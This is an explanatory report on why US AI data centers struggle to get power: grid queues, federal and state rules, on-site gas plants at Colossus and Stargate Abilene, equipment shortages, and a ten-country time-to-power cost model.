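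The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which operates the grid across much of the Great Plains, charges a site seeking to connect a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus $200,000 if the site needs a study of very fast electrical disturbances. SPP also requires equipment that can disconnect the site remotely, and normally limits changes in the site's demand to 20 MW per minute. At that rate, a 1,000 MW site would need 50 minutes to go from zero to full power, which is awkward for a training cluster whose chips all start and stop together.

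Sudden disconnections can also cause trouble. PJM has proposed requiring large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances, to prevent a repeat of an incident on 22 July 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

### Power plants have their own queue

New power plants go through a similar sequence of studies, but in a separate queue. Engineers test whether the grid can carry the plant's output. In PJM, the developer pays the full cost of the minimum network upgrades the project requires.

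A data center can have a finished substation and still lack a reliable supply, because three different things may be scarce:

- **Generation** means plants that can run when demand is highest. PJM pays plants in advance to be available, through a capacity auction. Its auction for 2027/28 fell 6,600 MW short of the reliability requirement, as Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026) reports.
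- **Transmission** means high-voltage lines from the plants to the region. When these are full, operators have to run more expensive plants closer to customers. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).
- **Local delivery** means substations and lines near the site. When xAI's first Memphis data center opened in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply it with only 8 MW.

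The first shortage is of generating capacity available at times of peak demand. The United States has added 172 GW of total capacity since 2010, but *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the capacity available at peak times has not grown. The grid operator PJM counts a gas plant at 78% of its rated capacity and a solar farm at 13%. At those rates, matching a 1,000 MW data center takes about 1,280 MW of gas or 7,700 MW of solar.

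### Why queues fill and projects drop out

Grid operators have traditionally studied connection requests in order of arrival and charged little to join the queue. Developers do not learn the cost of connecting until the study is finished, so they have reason to apply early at several places and keep the best offer. Some apply before they have a customer. These extra requests lengthen the queue, which gives everyone else more reason to apply early.

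Texas has the clearest example of a queue of large loads that far exceeds existing demand. In October 2025, data centers totalling 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state. By August 2026 the whole load queue had reached 474 GW, while ERCOT's record demand is a little over 90 GW. Data centers made up about 90% of the projects in the queue. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Vistra, a large power producer, blamed speculation by developers for overstated queues. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires applicants to prove that they control a site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, according to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

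Withdrawals cause further delay, because each study assumes that earlier projects will go ahead. Suppose plant A agrees to pay for a new line, and engineers then study plant B assuming that the line exists. If A withdraws, the engineers have to study B again, and B may have to pay for the line. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind project that was already running when a restudy raised its upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million.

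Most US grid operators now study projects in groups, so that projects share the cost of large upgrades and any one withdrawal affects the results less. They also ask developers for larger deposits and proof that they have rights to the land. S&P Global (2026) found that California's queue of power plants waiting to connect fell from 363 GW to 182 GW in three years after reforms of this kind, while the queues in ERCOT and SPP grew.

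### How long plants and loads wait

The best data on grid connection are for power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published its latest figures in July 2026, and the American Public Power Association summarises them. The evidence for loads, such as data centres, is mostly reported worst cases and one large sorting exercise in Texas.

| | Power plants | Large loads |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 2,061 GW nationally at the end of 2025 | 474 GW in ERCOT in August 2026 |
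| Time to connect | Median of more than 5 years from request to operation in 2025 | More than 5 years in some places; up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| Dropped or excluded | 75% of capacity requested in 2000–2020 had withdrawn by the end of 2025 | ERCOT excluded 61% of the capacity it sorted in September 2026 |

Only 13% of the plant capacity requested in 2000–2020 was operating by the end of 2025. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing an agreement. The wait grew from 22 months for plants built in 2008 to 55 months for those built in 2024, according to the previous edition of the laboratory's *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025). In a smaller sample, plants completed in 2024 spent a median of 35 months between agreement and operation, so faster studies alone would leave much of the delay in place.

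The seven-year wait for loads in Northern Virginia is a CSIS figure from about early 2025. In Texas, ERCOT placed 66.4 GW in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302.2 GW from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Some excluded projects may return, so the Texas percentage is not a withdrawal rate.

### Texas, PJM and Great Britain

ERCOT connects a new power plant before the wider network has room for all its output, and orders it to produce less when lines are full. This method, called connect and manage, saves time. Rand and colleagues found that requests to connect in ERCOT took about 23 months on average to reach an agreement, compared with 35 to 36 months in other regions. PJM supplied few of the dates behind that comparison, so it is better evidence of ERCOT's speed than of PJM's.

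The power plant's owner bears the main risk, because it loses sales whenever ERCOT orders the plant to cut its output. Texas can also end up with plenty of electricity in places where the grid cannot carry it to a data center during a heat wave.

PJM normally makes a plant wait for the upgrades it needs to deliver power at peak times. The plant can then earn capacity payments, and customers get a firmer supply. But demand may grow faster than PJM can connect plants, as the failed auction target suggests. Plants elsewhere can choose a service similar to ERCOT's, but it has been no faster. pv magazine USA's *ERCOT outperformed on interconnection in 2024 likely due to "connect and manage"* (2026) cites Duke University researchers who suspect that other operators study both kinds of request in much the same way.

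Great Britain has used its own form of connect and manage since 2010. A plant waits for essential local works but can connect before wider grid reinforcements are complete. Unlike ERCOT, the British system operator generally compensates plants when it tells them to reduce output, and consumers cover the cost, which has exceeded £1 billion a year. This reduces the risk for investors, but households may pay for wind power that the grid cannot use. Britain's queue still grew so long that in 2025 the operator began to reorder it by readiness and need.

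Data centers in Texas have faced delays despite connect and manage. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of them, and ERCOT paused both its first group study of large loads and approvals to energise data centers of 75 MW or more. A separate halt to environmental permits began in September and ended in November. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause.

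ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the state's utility commission on 17 December. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). A developer that chose Texas for its speed must now also consider political risk.

### Fitting a flexible site into a grid built for peaks

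Engineers size the grid for the few hours of highest demand, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data center that cuts its demand in those hours may be able to connect years before grid upgrades are ready.

Suppose a region's grid can reliably deliver 10,000 MW and existing customers use 9,700 MW at the yearly peak. A new 1,000 MW site would push the peak 700 MW over the limit. Suppose also that existing demand exceeds 9,000 MW in only 88 hours, or 1% of the year:

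| Hour | Existing demand (MW) | Room on the grid (MW) | Site's draw (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Busy | 9,300 | 700 | 700 |
| Yearly peak | 9,700 | 300 | 300 |

If existing demand is spread evenly between 9,000 and 9,700 MW during those 88 hours, the site cuts its use by an average of 350 MW. That totals 30,800 megawatt-hours, about 0.35% of what the site could use in a year.

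In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University applied this reasoning to most of the US power system. They estimated that the system could absorb 76 GW of new load if that load cut its yearly energy use by 0.25%, or 126 GW if it cut 1%. The study did not model transmission limits, which would keep data centers from using some of that capacity. It also estimated spare capacity from past demand, and a severe winter can strain the grid for many hours in a row.

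A training run can respond by saving its progress and pausing, which delays its finish. If the site shut down completely for all 88 hours during a 100-day run, the run would finish 3.7 days late. Inference is harder to postpone because users are waiting for answers, but a company with spare chips in another region can send requests there. A company can either move or postpone reinforcement learning attempts.

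A field trial in Phoenix, Arizona, tested part of this. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that software from Emerald AI cut the power of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours during peak demand. The software slowed or paused flexible jobs, protected urgent ones and kept the jobs within their agreed performance limits. The result is promising, but a cluster that size draws less than half a megawatt. A 25% cut would also be enough in only about a third of the 88 hours above, and the worst hour requires a 70% cut. Batteries or backup generators could supply the rest, though heavy use of diesel generators creates problems with fuel supply and running hours.

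### Federal rules since October 2025

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW (POWER, *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*, 2026). States have traditionally controlled service to retail customers, but the Energy Department asserted that connecting large loads to the transmission system falls within FERC's authority. In its next major order, FERC avoided deciding whether it has that authority (Akin Gump, *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*).

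That order, on 18 December 2025, covered data centers built beside power plants in PJM. It required three new services, which Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* describes:

- **Interim service** supplies power when the grid can spare it, until the upgrades for full service are complete.
- **Firm contract demand** guarantees power up to an agreed number of megawatts and allows no more.
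- **Non-firm contract demand** supplies power that PJM can interrupt.

On 18 June 2026, FERC issued an order on large loads in general. It told six regional operators, including PJM, to either defend their existing rules or propose new ones, rather than setting a national rule. ERCOT is outside FERC's authority here. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this was less than the Trump administration had wanted. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

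PJM also tried to link new loads to new supply by proposing to curtail large loads that did not bring matching generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC had also denied a complaint seeking authority for PJM to reject large loads, according to RTO Insider.

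By 1 December 2026 all six grid operators had filed proposals, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares. PJM wants to study loads and power plants in a single 12-month cycle. Customers on its interruptible services would have to show that they can cut demand within five minutes. A customer that failed to do so would be suspended for 120 days, and would lose the service after a second failure. SPP already offers interruptible service for up to seven years to sites waiting for upgrades or generation. ISO New England would require customers who want firm service to bring new power supply.

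These are still proposals. PJM has asked FERC to rule within 120 days of its 16 November filing, and expects to open the first combined cycle in late November 2027. Even if FERC approves the plan, the first study results are unlikely before late 2028, and construction comes after that.

### Who pays, and what happens to household bills

Data centers can raise household bills by adding to the cost of wires and generation. For example, if a utility builds a 1,000 MW connection and the site opens at half that size, other customers may have to pay for the unused capacity.

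PJM spreads the cost of local upgrades for new loads across the utility's zone and shares some regional costs more widely. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in the zone of Dominion, a Virginia utility, had led to around $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Data centers drove much of that growth, according to Buckeye, which has an interest in the dispute because its members help to pay.

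Regulators are trying to use contracts to make data centers pay more of these costs. A draft Texas agreement would make large loads pay the full cost of their own connection facilities, contribute to transmission works and pay a minimum bill based on the peak demand in their contract. SPP would limit shared funding to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million per connection, whichever is lower. A 1,000 MW site would therefore pay for everything above $25 million.

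PJM bases its main transmission charge on demand at peak times, so the flexible site in the earlier example could pay for 300 MW while using 1,000 MW for almost the whole year. FERC commissioner Judy Chang has argued for a minimum charge so that large loads pay for their reliance on the system.

Contracts for wires do little about the price of generation, where the evidence of higher bills is strongest. The cost of PJM's capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the larger figure to existing and expected data center demand. Works in Progress reports that the auction would have cost 63% less, or about $9.3 billion less, if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects stuck in its queue. These two amounts overlap, because in a tight market either lower demand or more supply would have reduced the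 same price.

The $12.5 billion increase comes to about $187 per person for the year across PJM's region of roughly 67 million people, although businesses pay a large share of it. Growth in demand does not always raise bills. A study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities spread fixed costs over more sales. That works while the grid has spare capacity, but PJM now has too little. In November 2026, consumer advocates asked FERC to postpone PJM's December capacity auction because of data centers' effect on bills (Monterose, 2026, *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*).

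## Power generated on site and the equipment it needs

A developer that cannot wait years for a full grid connection can build its own power plant beside the data center. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power. Texas alone had issued permits for about 26 GW of gas generation at data centers by November 2026, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* by Cleanview, a data firm that tracks energy projects.

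### What a site needs to run by itself

Most on-site plants burn natural gas in turbines or in piston engines like those on ships. On the grid, hundreds of plants back each other up, but a site without a grid connection needs its own spare generators. Spares are cheaper to provide when each machine is small. A 1,000 MW site that runs on two 500 MW turbines needs a third in case one fails, for a total of 1,500 MW. The plant that Texas approved for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus has 620 engines of about 4.2 MW each. A 1,000 MW site would need 240 of these. If each engine were out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others, 25 spares, or about 105 MW, would be enough more than 99% of the time.

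The site also needs batteries, because a training cluster's demand rises and falls faster than a turbine can change its output. These swings damaged the gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis, according to a CNBC film summarised in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026).

Small gas turbines producing a combined 1,000 MW burn roughly 210 million cubic feet of gas a day, so a gigawatt site usually needs its own pipeline. Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, so the plant needs an air permit. In the United States, a plant with low enough emissions can apply for a "minor" permit, while a "major" permit can take years. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes a New Jersey project for Microsoft whose developer secured 400 MW of engines from a company that makes them for cruise ships, but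 repeatedly failed to get even the minor permit.

### Comparing the sources of power

The table is based on an assumed gas price of $4 per million British thermal units and typical efficiencies of 54% for large turbines, 37% for small ones, 41% for engines and 50% for fuel cells. The large turbines are combined-cycle plants, which use their exhaust heat to make more electricity. Fuel cells convert gas to electricity without burning it.

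| Source | Delivery | Fuel cost per kWh | CO2 per kWh | Practical scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | Up to 7 years | 2.5 cents | 340 g | Hundreds of megawatts per unit |
| Small gas turbines | Shorter, but lengthening since 2025 | 3.7 cents | 490 g | About 15–50 MW per unit |
| Gas engines | In stages; one 2 GW order runs from 2026 to 2030 | 3.3 cents | 440 g, plus some unburnt methane | A few megawatts per unit, in hundreds |
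| Fuel cells | Months for small systems | 2.7 cents | 360 g, with very little smog | Mostly below 10 MW until recently |
| Solar with batteries | 1–2 years to build | None | None in operation | Limited by land |

The equipment often costs more than the fuel. A gas plant bought for $2,000 per kilowatt and running at 80% of capacity adds about 3.3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour if the owner pays it off over 15 years at 8% interest. If the site needs the plant for only five years, it adds about 7 cents, less whatever the owner recovers by selling it.

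Supplying 1,000 MW around the clock from solar alone would take about 4,000 MW of panels, assuming they average 25% of their capacity, and some 16 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries for the night. The panels would cover around 100 square kilometres. At $1,100 per kilowatt of panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour of batteries, repaid over 20 years, the power would cost about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the site would still run short during a cloudy week. Developers therefore tend to combine sources. Google's Meitner Energy Center in Texas will pair a data center with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*).

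AI companies can afford expensive electricity. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center earns $10–12 million a year per megawatt (cited in Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). An extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $438,000 a year per megawatt, or about 4% of that amount. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100 MW American site that uses gas until its grid connection is ready. Doubling the price of turbines reduced the site's lifetime value by $168 million and doubling the price of gas by $20 million, while a one-year delay cost $543 million.

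New nuclear plants take too long to build to supply the sites of the next few years. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies Memphis, plans to start commercial operation of its first small reactor, at Clinch River, in 2033, and S&P Global (2025) notes that this date may depend on a federal grant. The reactor's 300 MW would cover about a quarter of the IT power that Colossus 2 already has. Existing reactors can supply data centers sooner, but few have power to spare.

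### Colossus: from turbines to the grid

xAI announced its first Memphis data center, now called Colossus 1, in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines. The local utility raised the site's grid supply from 8 MW to 50 MW over the summer, but 100,000 chips needed about 155 MW, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer gets 150MW power boost*. TVA's board approved 150 MW on 7 November 2024, as Saad (2024), in *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*, reported.

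On 1 May 2025, xAI connected a new substation that supplies the site with grid power. The company had also installed 150 MW of batteries, and it kept about half the turbines running for the site's second phase, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). xAI paid for the substation and agreed to cut its use of grid power when demand is high. In its *2025 xAI Update* (2025), the local utility, MLGW, projected another 150 MW by December 2025.

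xAI had no air permit for the turbines. It relied on a local rule that let temporary generators run for up to 364 days without one. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents opponents of the project, photographed 35 turbines from the air. Memphis's mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images showed more than 30 in use, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Together they could produce up to 421 MW. On 2 July the county health department approved 15 turbines with a total of 247 MW, as *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* reports. The department required equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and said xAI met all the applicable rules, according to the Tri-State Defender.

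The evidence on harm is less clear than the evidence on permits. SELC cites a satellite study that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived, but a change that small could have other causes.

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that temporary turbines need federal permits (Jacobs, *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*). By then xAI was repeating the approach on a larger scale for Colossus 2. That data center is in Memphis, but its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators allowed portable equipment to run for a year without air permits.

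On 10 March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April over the unpermitted turbines, and in June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that closing the plant would threaten AI innovation and national security. By July the site had 69 temporary turbines and about 1,775 MW of capacity, and neighbours complained of constant noise. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, later agreed with state regulators to remove all 69 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*).

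By 1 December 2026 TVA had connected Colossus 2 to the grid. Elon Musk said the connection would provide almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm this or say how much power was available immediately (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). Mississippi regulators had upheld the permit for the 41 turbines in November, so the site will probably keep a large gas plant. SpaceX also plans to install 3.3 GWh of batteries there, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. They could supply 1.2 GW for less than three hours.

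### Stargate Abilene: gas as a supplement

Crusoe, the company building OpenAI's Abilene campus, applied in 2024 to build a 360 MW gas plant there, and Texas approved it six days later. Construction of the first two data center buildings began that September. Crusoe ordered 10 small turbines derived from jet engines in December and 19 more in June 2025. The first buildings opened after 12 months, the fastest construction Cleanview had measured.

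Progress then slowed. During the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time. Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were still not running in June. In September Crusoe said it was supplying the campus's first 1.2 GW from the grid and a 300 MW gas plant while it waited for more grid capacity (Saxena, 2026, *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*).

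Amazon's New Carlisle site, which runs on grid power, began construction at about the same time as Abilene. It passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Cleanview concludes that the grid proved faster. Two sites are too few to settle this, because Amazon had a suitable grid connection available and Abilene's delays also involved buildings and cooling. Crusoe's chief executive put the company's costs at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants. A building without chips typically costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. The difference seems too large to come from the gas plants alone.

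### Waits for turbines and transformers

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. After losing money when an earlier gas boom collapsed in the 2000s, the three at first raised prices rather than greatly expanding output, and waits grew to as long as seven years. Mitsubishi Heavy has since said it will double production. Buyers moved to small turbines, then to engines and fuel cells, and waits for small turbines also grew. Circe Energy, a Texas developer, has ordered about 2 GW of gas generation from Cummins, the last of which will not arrive until 2030 (Circe Energy, 2026).

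Generating power on site still requires transformers, which change the voltage of electricity and are in short supply. A large plant needs them to send its power across the campus, just as a grid connection needs them at the substation. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect generators, though these waits may have changed since. The main suppliers include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and the South Korean companies Hyosung and HD Hyundai Electric.

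Imports met about 71% of US demand for large power transformers in 2023. Wood Mackenzie estimated the share at 80% for 2025, but for a broader category of power transformers, so comparing the two does not show that dependence has grown. Hyosung and others have been expanding factories in the United States, but only one US company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the special steel for transformer cores.

### The US order on foreign grid equipment

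On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed an order that could restrict some of this equipment. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) gives two security reasons: a foreign government might use hidden access to control equipment remotely, or a trade disruption might cut off supplies.

News reports often call the order a ban, but it prohibits a purchase or installation only if the Energy Secretary determines both of the following:

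- The equipment, or a critical part, software or service associated with it, comes from a supplier tied to a "Covered Foreign Entity". This means a country under a US arms embargo or sanctions regime, or another that the Secretary adds.
- The transaction creates an undue risk of sabotage, supply disruption or catastrophic damage, or another unacceptable risk to national security.

The list includes substation transformers, turbines, generators of all sizes, batteries, circuit breakers, control systems and inverters, which convert power from solar panels and batteries for the grid. It also covers backup power supplies for critical infrastructure but excludes local distribution. The Secretary can order owners to disconnect or replace equipment they already have, after considering reliability and whether secure replacements are available. Lawyers doubt that the underlying statute allows this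 where no foreign owner retains an interest, according to National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026).

The order does not mention China, but *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026) counts 24 affected countries and finds that only China among them sells the United States a wide range of power equipment. The order is therefore unlikely to target the main Western, Japanese and South Korean makers of turbines and transformers, though it could target their Chinese components.

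The Energy Department has until 24 December 2026 to publish rules, according to McGuireWoods (2026). Until then, buyers risk paying for equipment they will not be allowed to install. Mondaq's *Federal Actions Banning Foreign Grid Equipment Cause Uncertainty For Energy Infrastructure Projects* argues that buyers may postpone purchases and later face longer waits and higher prices from a smaller pool of suppliers. *Trump grid order likely to cause energy storage delays, cancellations* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects delays and cancellations of battery projects. The argument is strongest for batteries and weaker for large transformers, most of which the United States buys from countries such as South Korea and Mexico. It is also unclear whether the rules will cover a power plant that serves only one data center and never connects to the grid.

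### What on-site power still depends on

China makes about three quarters of the world's lithium-ion battery cells. It also produces more than 90% of the graphite anodes and nearly all the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate cells, the type in most grid batteries. An American factory that assembles batteries can therefore still rely on Chinese suppliers. In October 2025 China announced that exports of some batteries and battery materials would need licences, but it suspended the requirement a month later. China is also the largest producer of transformers, but buyers have other large suppliers.

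American sites depend less on foreign suppliers for gas, because the United States is the world's largest producer. But local decisions can still keep gas from reaching a site. In March 2026, New Mexico's State Land Office blocked a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a Stargate site that plans to use 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

On-site power therefore shifts most of a cluster's dependence from the grid to other suppliers and regulators. Its main benefit is that the cluster can start running sooner. That may justify using it, but the companies behind both Colossus and Abilene sought more grid power once the sites were running.

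## How time to power decides which countries get the sites

Companies that want to build large AI sites face grid queues and equipment shortages in most countries, but the delays vary widely. Time to power is the time from a project's approval until its first chips run on reliable electricity. In a June 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated time to power in ten countries and used a financial model to calculate the cost of delays. They concluded that speed matters more than electricity prices or taxes to a company choosing where to build. The conclusion is sound for countries with similar electricity prices but weaker for countries where electricity is much more expensive.

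### A 100 MW data center in ten countries

The model puts the same 100 MW data center in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, it subtracts the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes from twelve years of revenue. It then adds a final value for the business, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

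Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the site rents out Nvidia GB200 chips at $10 an hour and keeps them busy 70% of the time. Revenue starts at nearly $200 million a month. The rental price falls as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. The model discounts future income by 6% a year after inflation, which is roughly what large technology companies pay for capital. Each result is the average of a case where the site waits for a grid connection and a case where it runs on small gas turbines or engines until the connection is ready.

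The American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay reduces its value by roughly $550 million, or 5.5%. Doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million, losing typical state tax incentives by $338 million, and a 20% tariff on servers, of which buyers bear 60%, by $172 million. Differences in land and labour costs matter much less, because computing equipment accounts for 70–80% of the initial investment and costs about the same everywhere.

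Time to power is shortest in the UAE, at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. It is 34 months in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, and between two and three years in most of the other countries. The UAE also ranks first in value, 3.5% ahead of the United States. Finland, Canada and India come next, and Germany is last. These figures exclude the effects of the war with Iran.

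Small changes in timing alter the order:

- If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth.
- If they were nine months faster, it would overtake the UAE.
- If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth place to second.

The timelines involve considerable judgment. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 20 sites in Epoch AI's database, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and the database may favour unusually fast projects. The UAE estimate depends heavily on one unfinished project, and the estimate of 39 months for a grid connection in India relies mainly on two. All the estimates assume a fairly welcoming jurisdiction, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts. They also exclude early planning,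 land permits and the year a site needs to reach full capacity.

### Where the $550 million comes from

Nearly all the cost of a delay follows from the discount rate. If every payment and every receipt moves back by a year, the project keeps 1/1.06 of its value:

Loss = 1 − 1/1.06 ≈ 5.7%

The same calculation comes close to the model's results for other delays:

| Delay | Loss in the Carnegie model | Loss from discounting $10 billion at 6% |
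|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $145 million |
| 6 months | $353 million | $287 million |
| 1 year | $543 million | $566 million |
| 18 months | $877 million | $837 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that their figures rise unevenly because the model discounts in whole years. A delay would cost any $10 billion project about the same amount, whatever it produced.

The size of the loss therefore depends on the site's value, which depends mostly on the rental price of chips. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If lower revenue reduces the value at the same rate, a 12% fall in revenue would bring it down to about $8 billion. A one-year delay would then cost no more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A 12% fall is plausible because the $10 rental price is based on published on-demand prices, and large customers with long contracts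 usually pay less.

Industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in America, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. By the model's arithmetic, paying three times the American price would cost a 100 MW site about $880 million, while Britain's extra ten months of waiting would cost about $470 million. Cheaper power could therefore help Britain more than faster approvals would.

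Speed does not explain most of the UAE's 3.5% lead either. A two-month advantage is worth about 1% of the site's value. Since revenue in the model is the same in every country, the rest of the lead must come from lower taxes or costs.

Two omissions make the model's cost of delay too low. The first is that chips age. In the model, a company whose project runs late also buys its chips later, but a company that already has the chips loses part of their useful life. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per megawatt for Fairwater Atlanta, the computing equipment for a 100 MW site would cost around $2.3 billion. Leaving it idle for one year of a four-year life would waste nearly $600 million, roughly doubling the cost of the delay. The company could avoid some of this loss by installing the chips at another site.

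The model also leaves out what a developer loses when its competitors get ahead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that earlier compute leads to better models, more customers and better tools for building the next model, but they value compute only at its rental price. The record for compute at one site has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so a site designed to match the record would have less than a third of it if it opened a year late. This loss is hard to price, but for a company training frontier models it could easily exceed the other losses.

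### From 100 MW to a gigawatt

Mid-2024 was the last time a 100 MW site was among the world's largest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say their financial results also apply to a 1 GW site, because the costs of servers, networks and most construction grow in proportion to computing capacity. On that basis, a one-year delay to a 1 GW site would cost about $5.5 billion.

The timelines are harder to apply to gigawatt sites, which need far more generating equipment or a much larger grid connection. The model allows one year between the first chips and full capacity, but the developers of a 720 MW site in Northumberland, England, expect it to start operating in 2030 and to be complete in 2036. A planned training run has to wait until the site has enough chips for it, which may be years after the site opens.

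The American timeline comes mostly from sites far larger than 100 MW, while the main Indian examples were 80 and 134 MW. The comparison may therefore understate the American advantage in building training clusters.

Time to power also does not fully explain where companies build. Finland, Canada and India are within 5.5% of the United States in the model, yet countries other than the United States and China hold a combined share of only about 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022. The model omits export licences, security and a company's existing staff and suppliers, all of which favour building at home.

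### American demand and supply to 2030

AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a digest of the group's research. If the United States' share of that capacity was similar to its 72% share of compute, it had about 22 GW.

Forecasts for 2030 vary by a factor of two. In August 2025, S&P Global reported a forecast by EPRI and Epoch AI that American AI demand would rise from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. The starting figure now looks much too low, even allowing for the difference between average demand and installed capacity. In July 2025, Anthropic expected the American AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) calculates that American AI data centers could reach 100 GW by 2030 if growth continues. All of American industry used an average of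 120 GW in 2025. Reaching 100 GW from 22 GW would require growth of 35–40% a year, well below the recent pace.

Forecasts based on developers' plans need more caution. In early 2025, CSIS used data on projects under development to estimate that more than 80 GW of American data center capacity of all kinds could open by 2030. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an announcement is only a claim on power, land and political permission. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data centers' requests for power disappear once developers have to pay.

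American power plants have a total rated capacity of about 1,318 GW. The table estimates how much new plants would add at peak times by applying PJM's ratings to the additions that CSIS listed in early 2025. The solar row assumes five years of construction at the 2024 record of 30 GW a year.

| Source | Possible additions by 2030 | Capacity at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, Energy Information Administration's list | 30 GW | 23 GW |
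| Gas, S&P's wider list | 70 GW | 55 GW |
| Solar | 150 GW | 20 GW |
| Nuclear restarts and upgrades | 5 GW | 5 GW |

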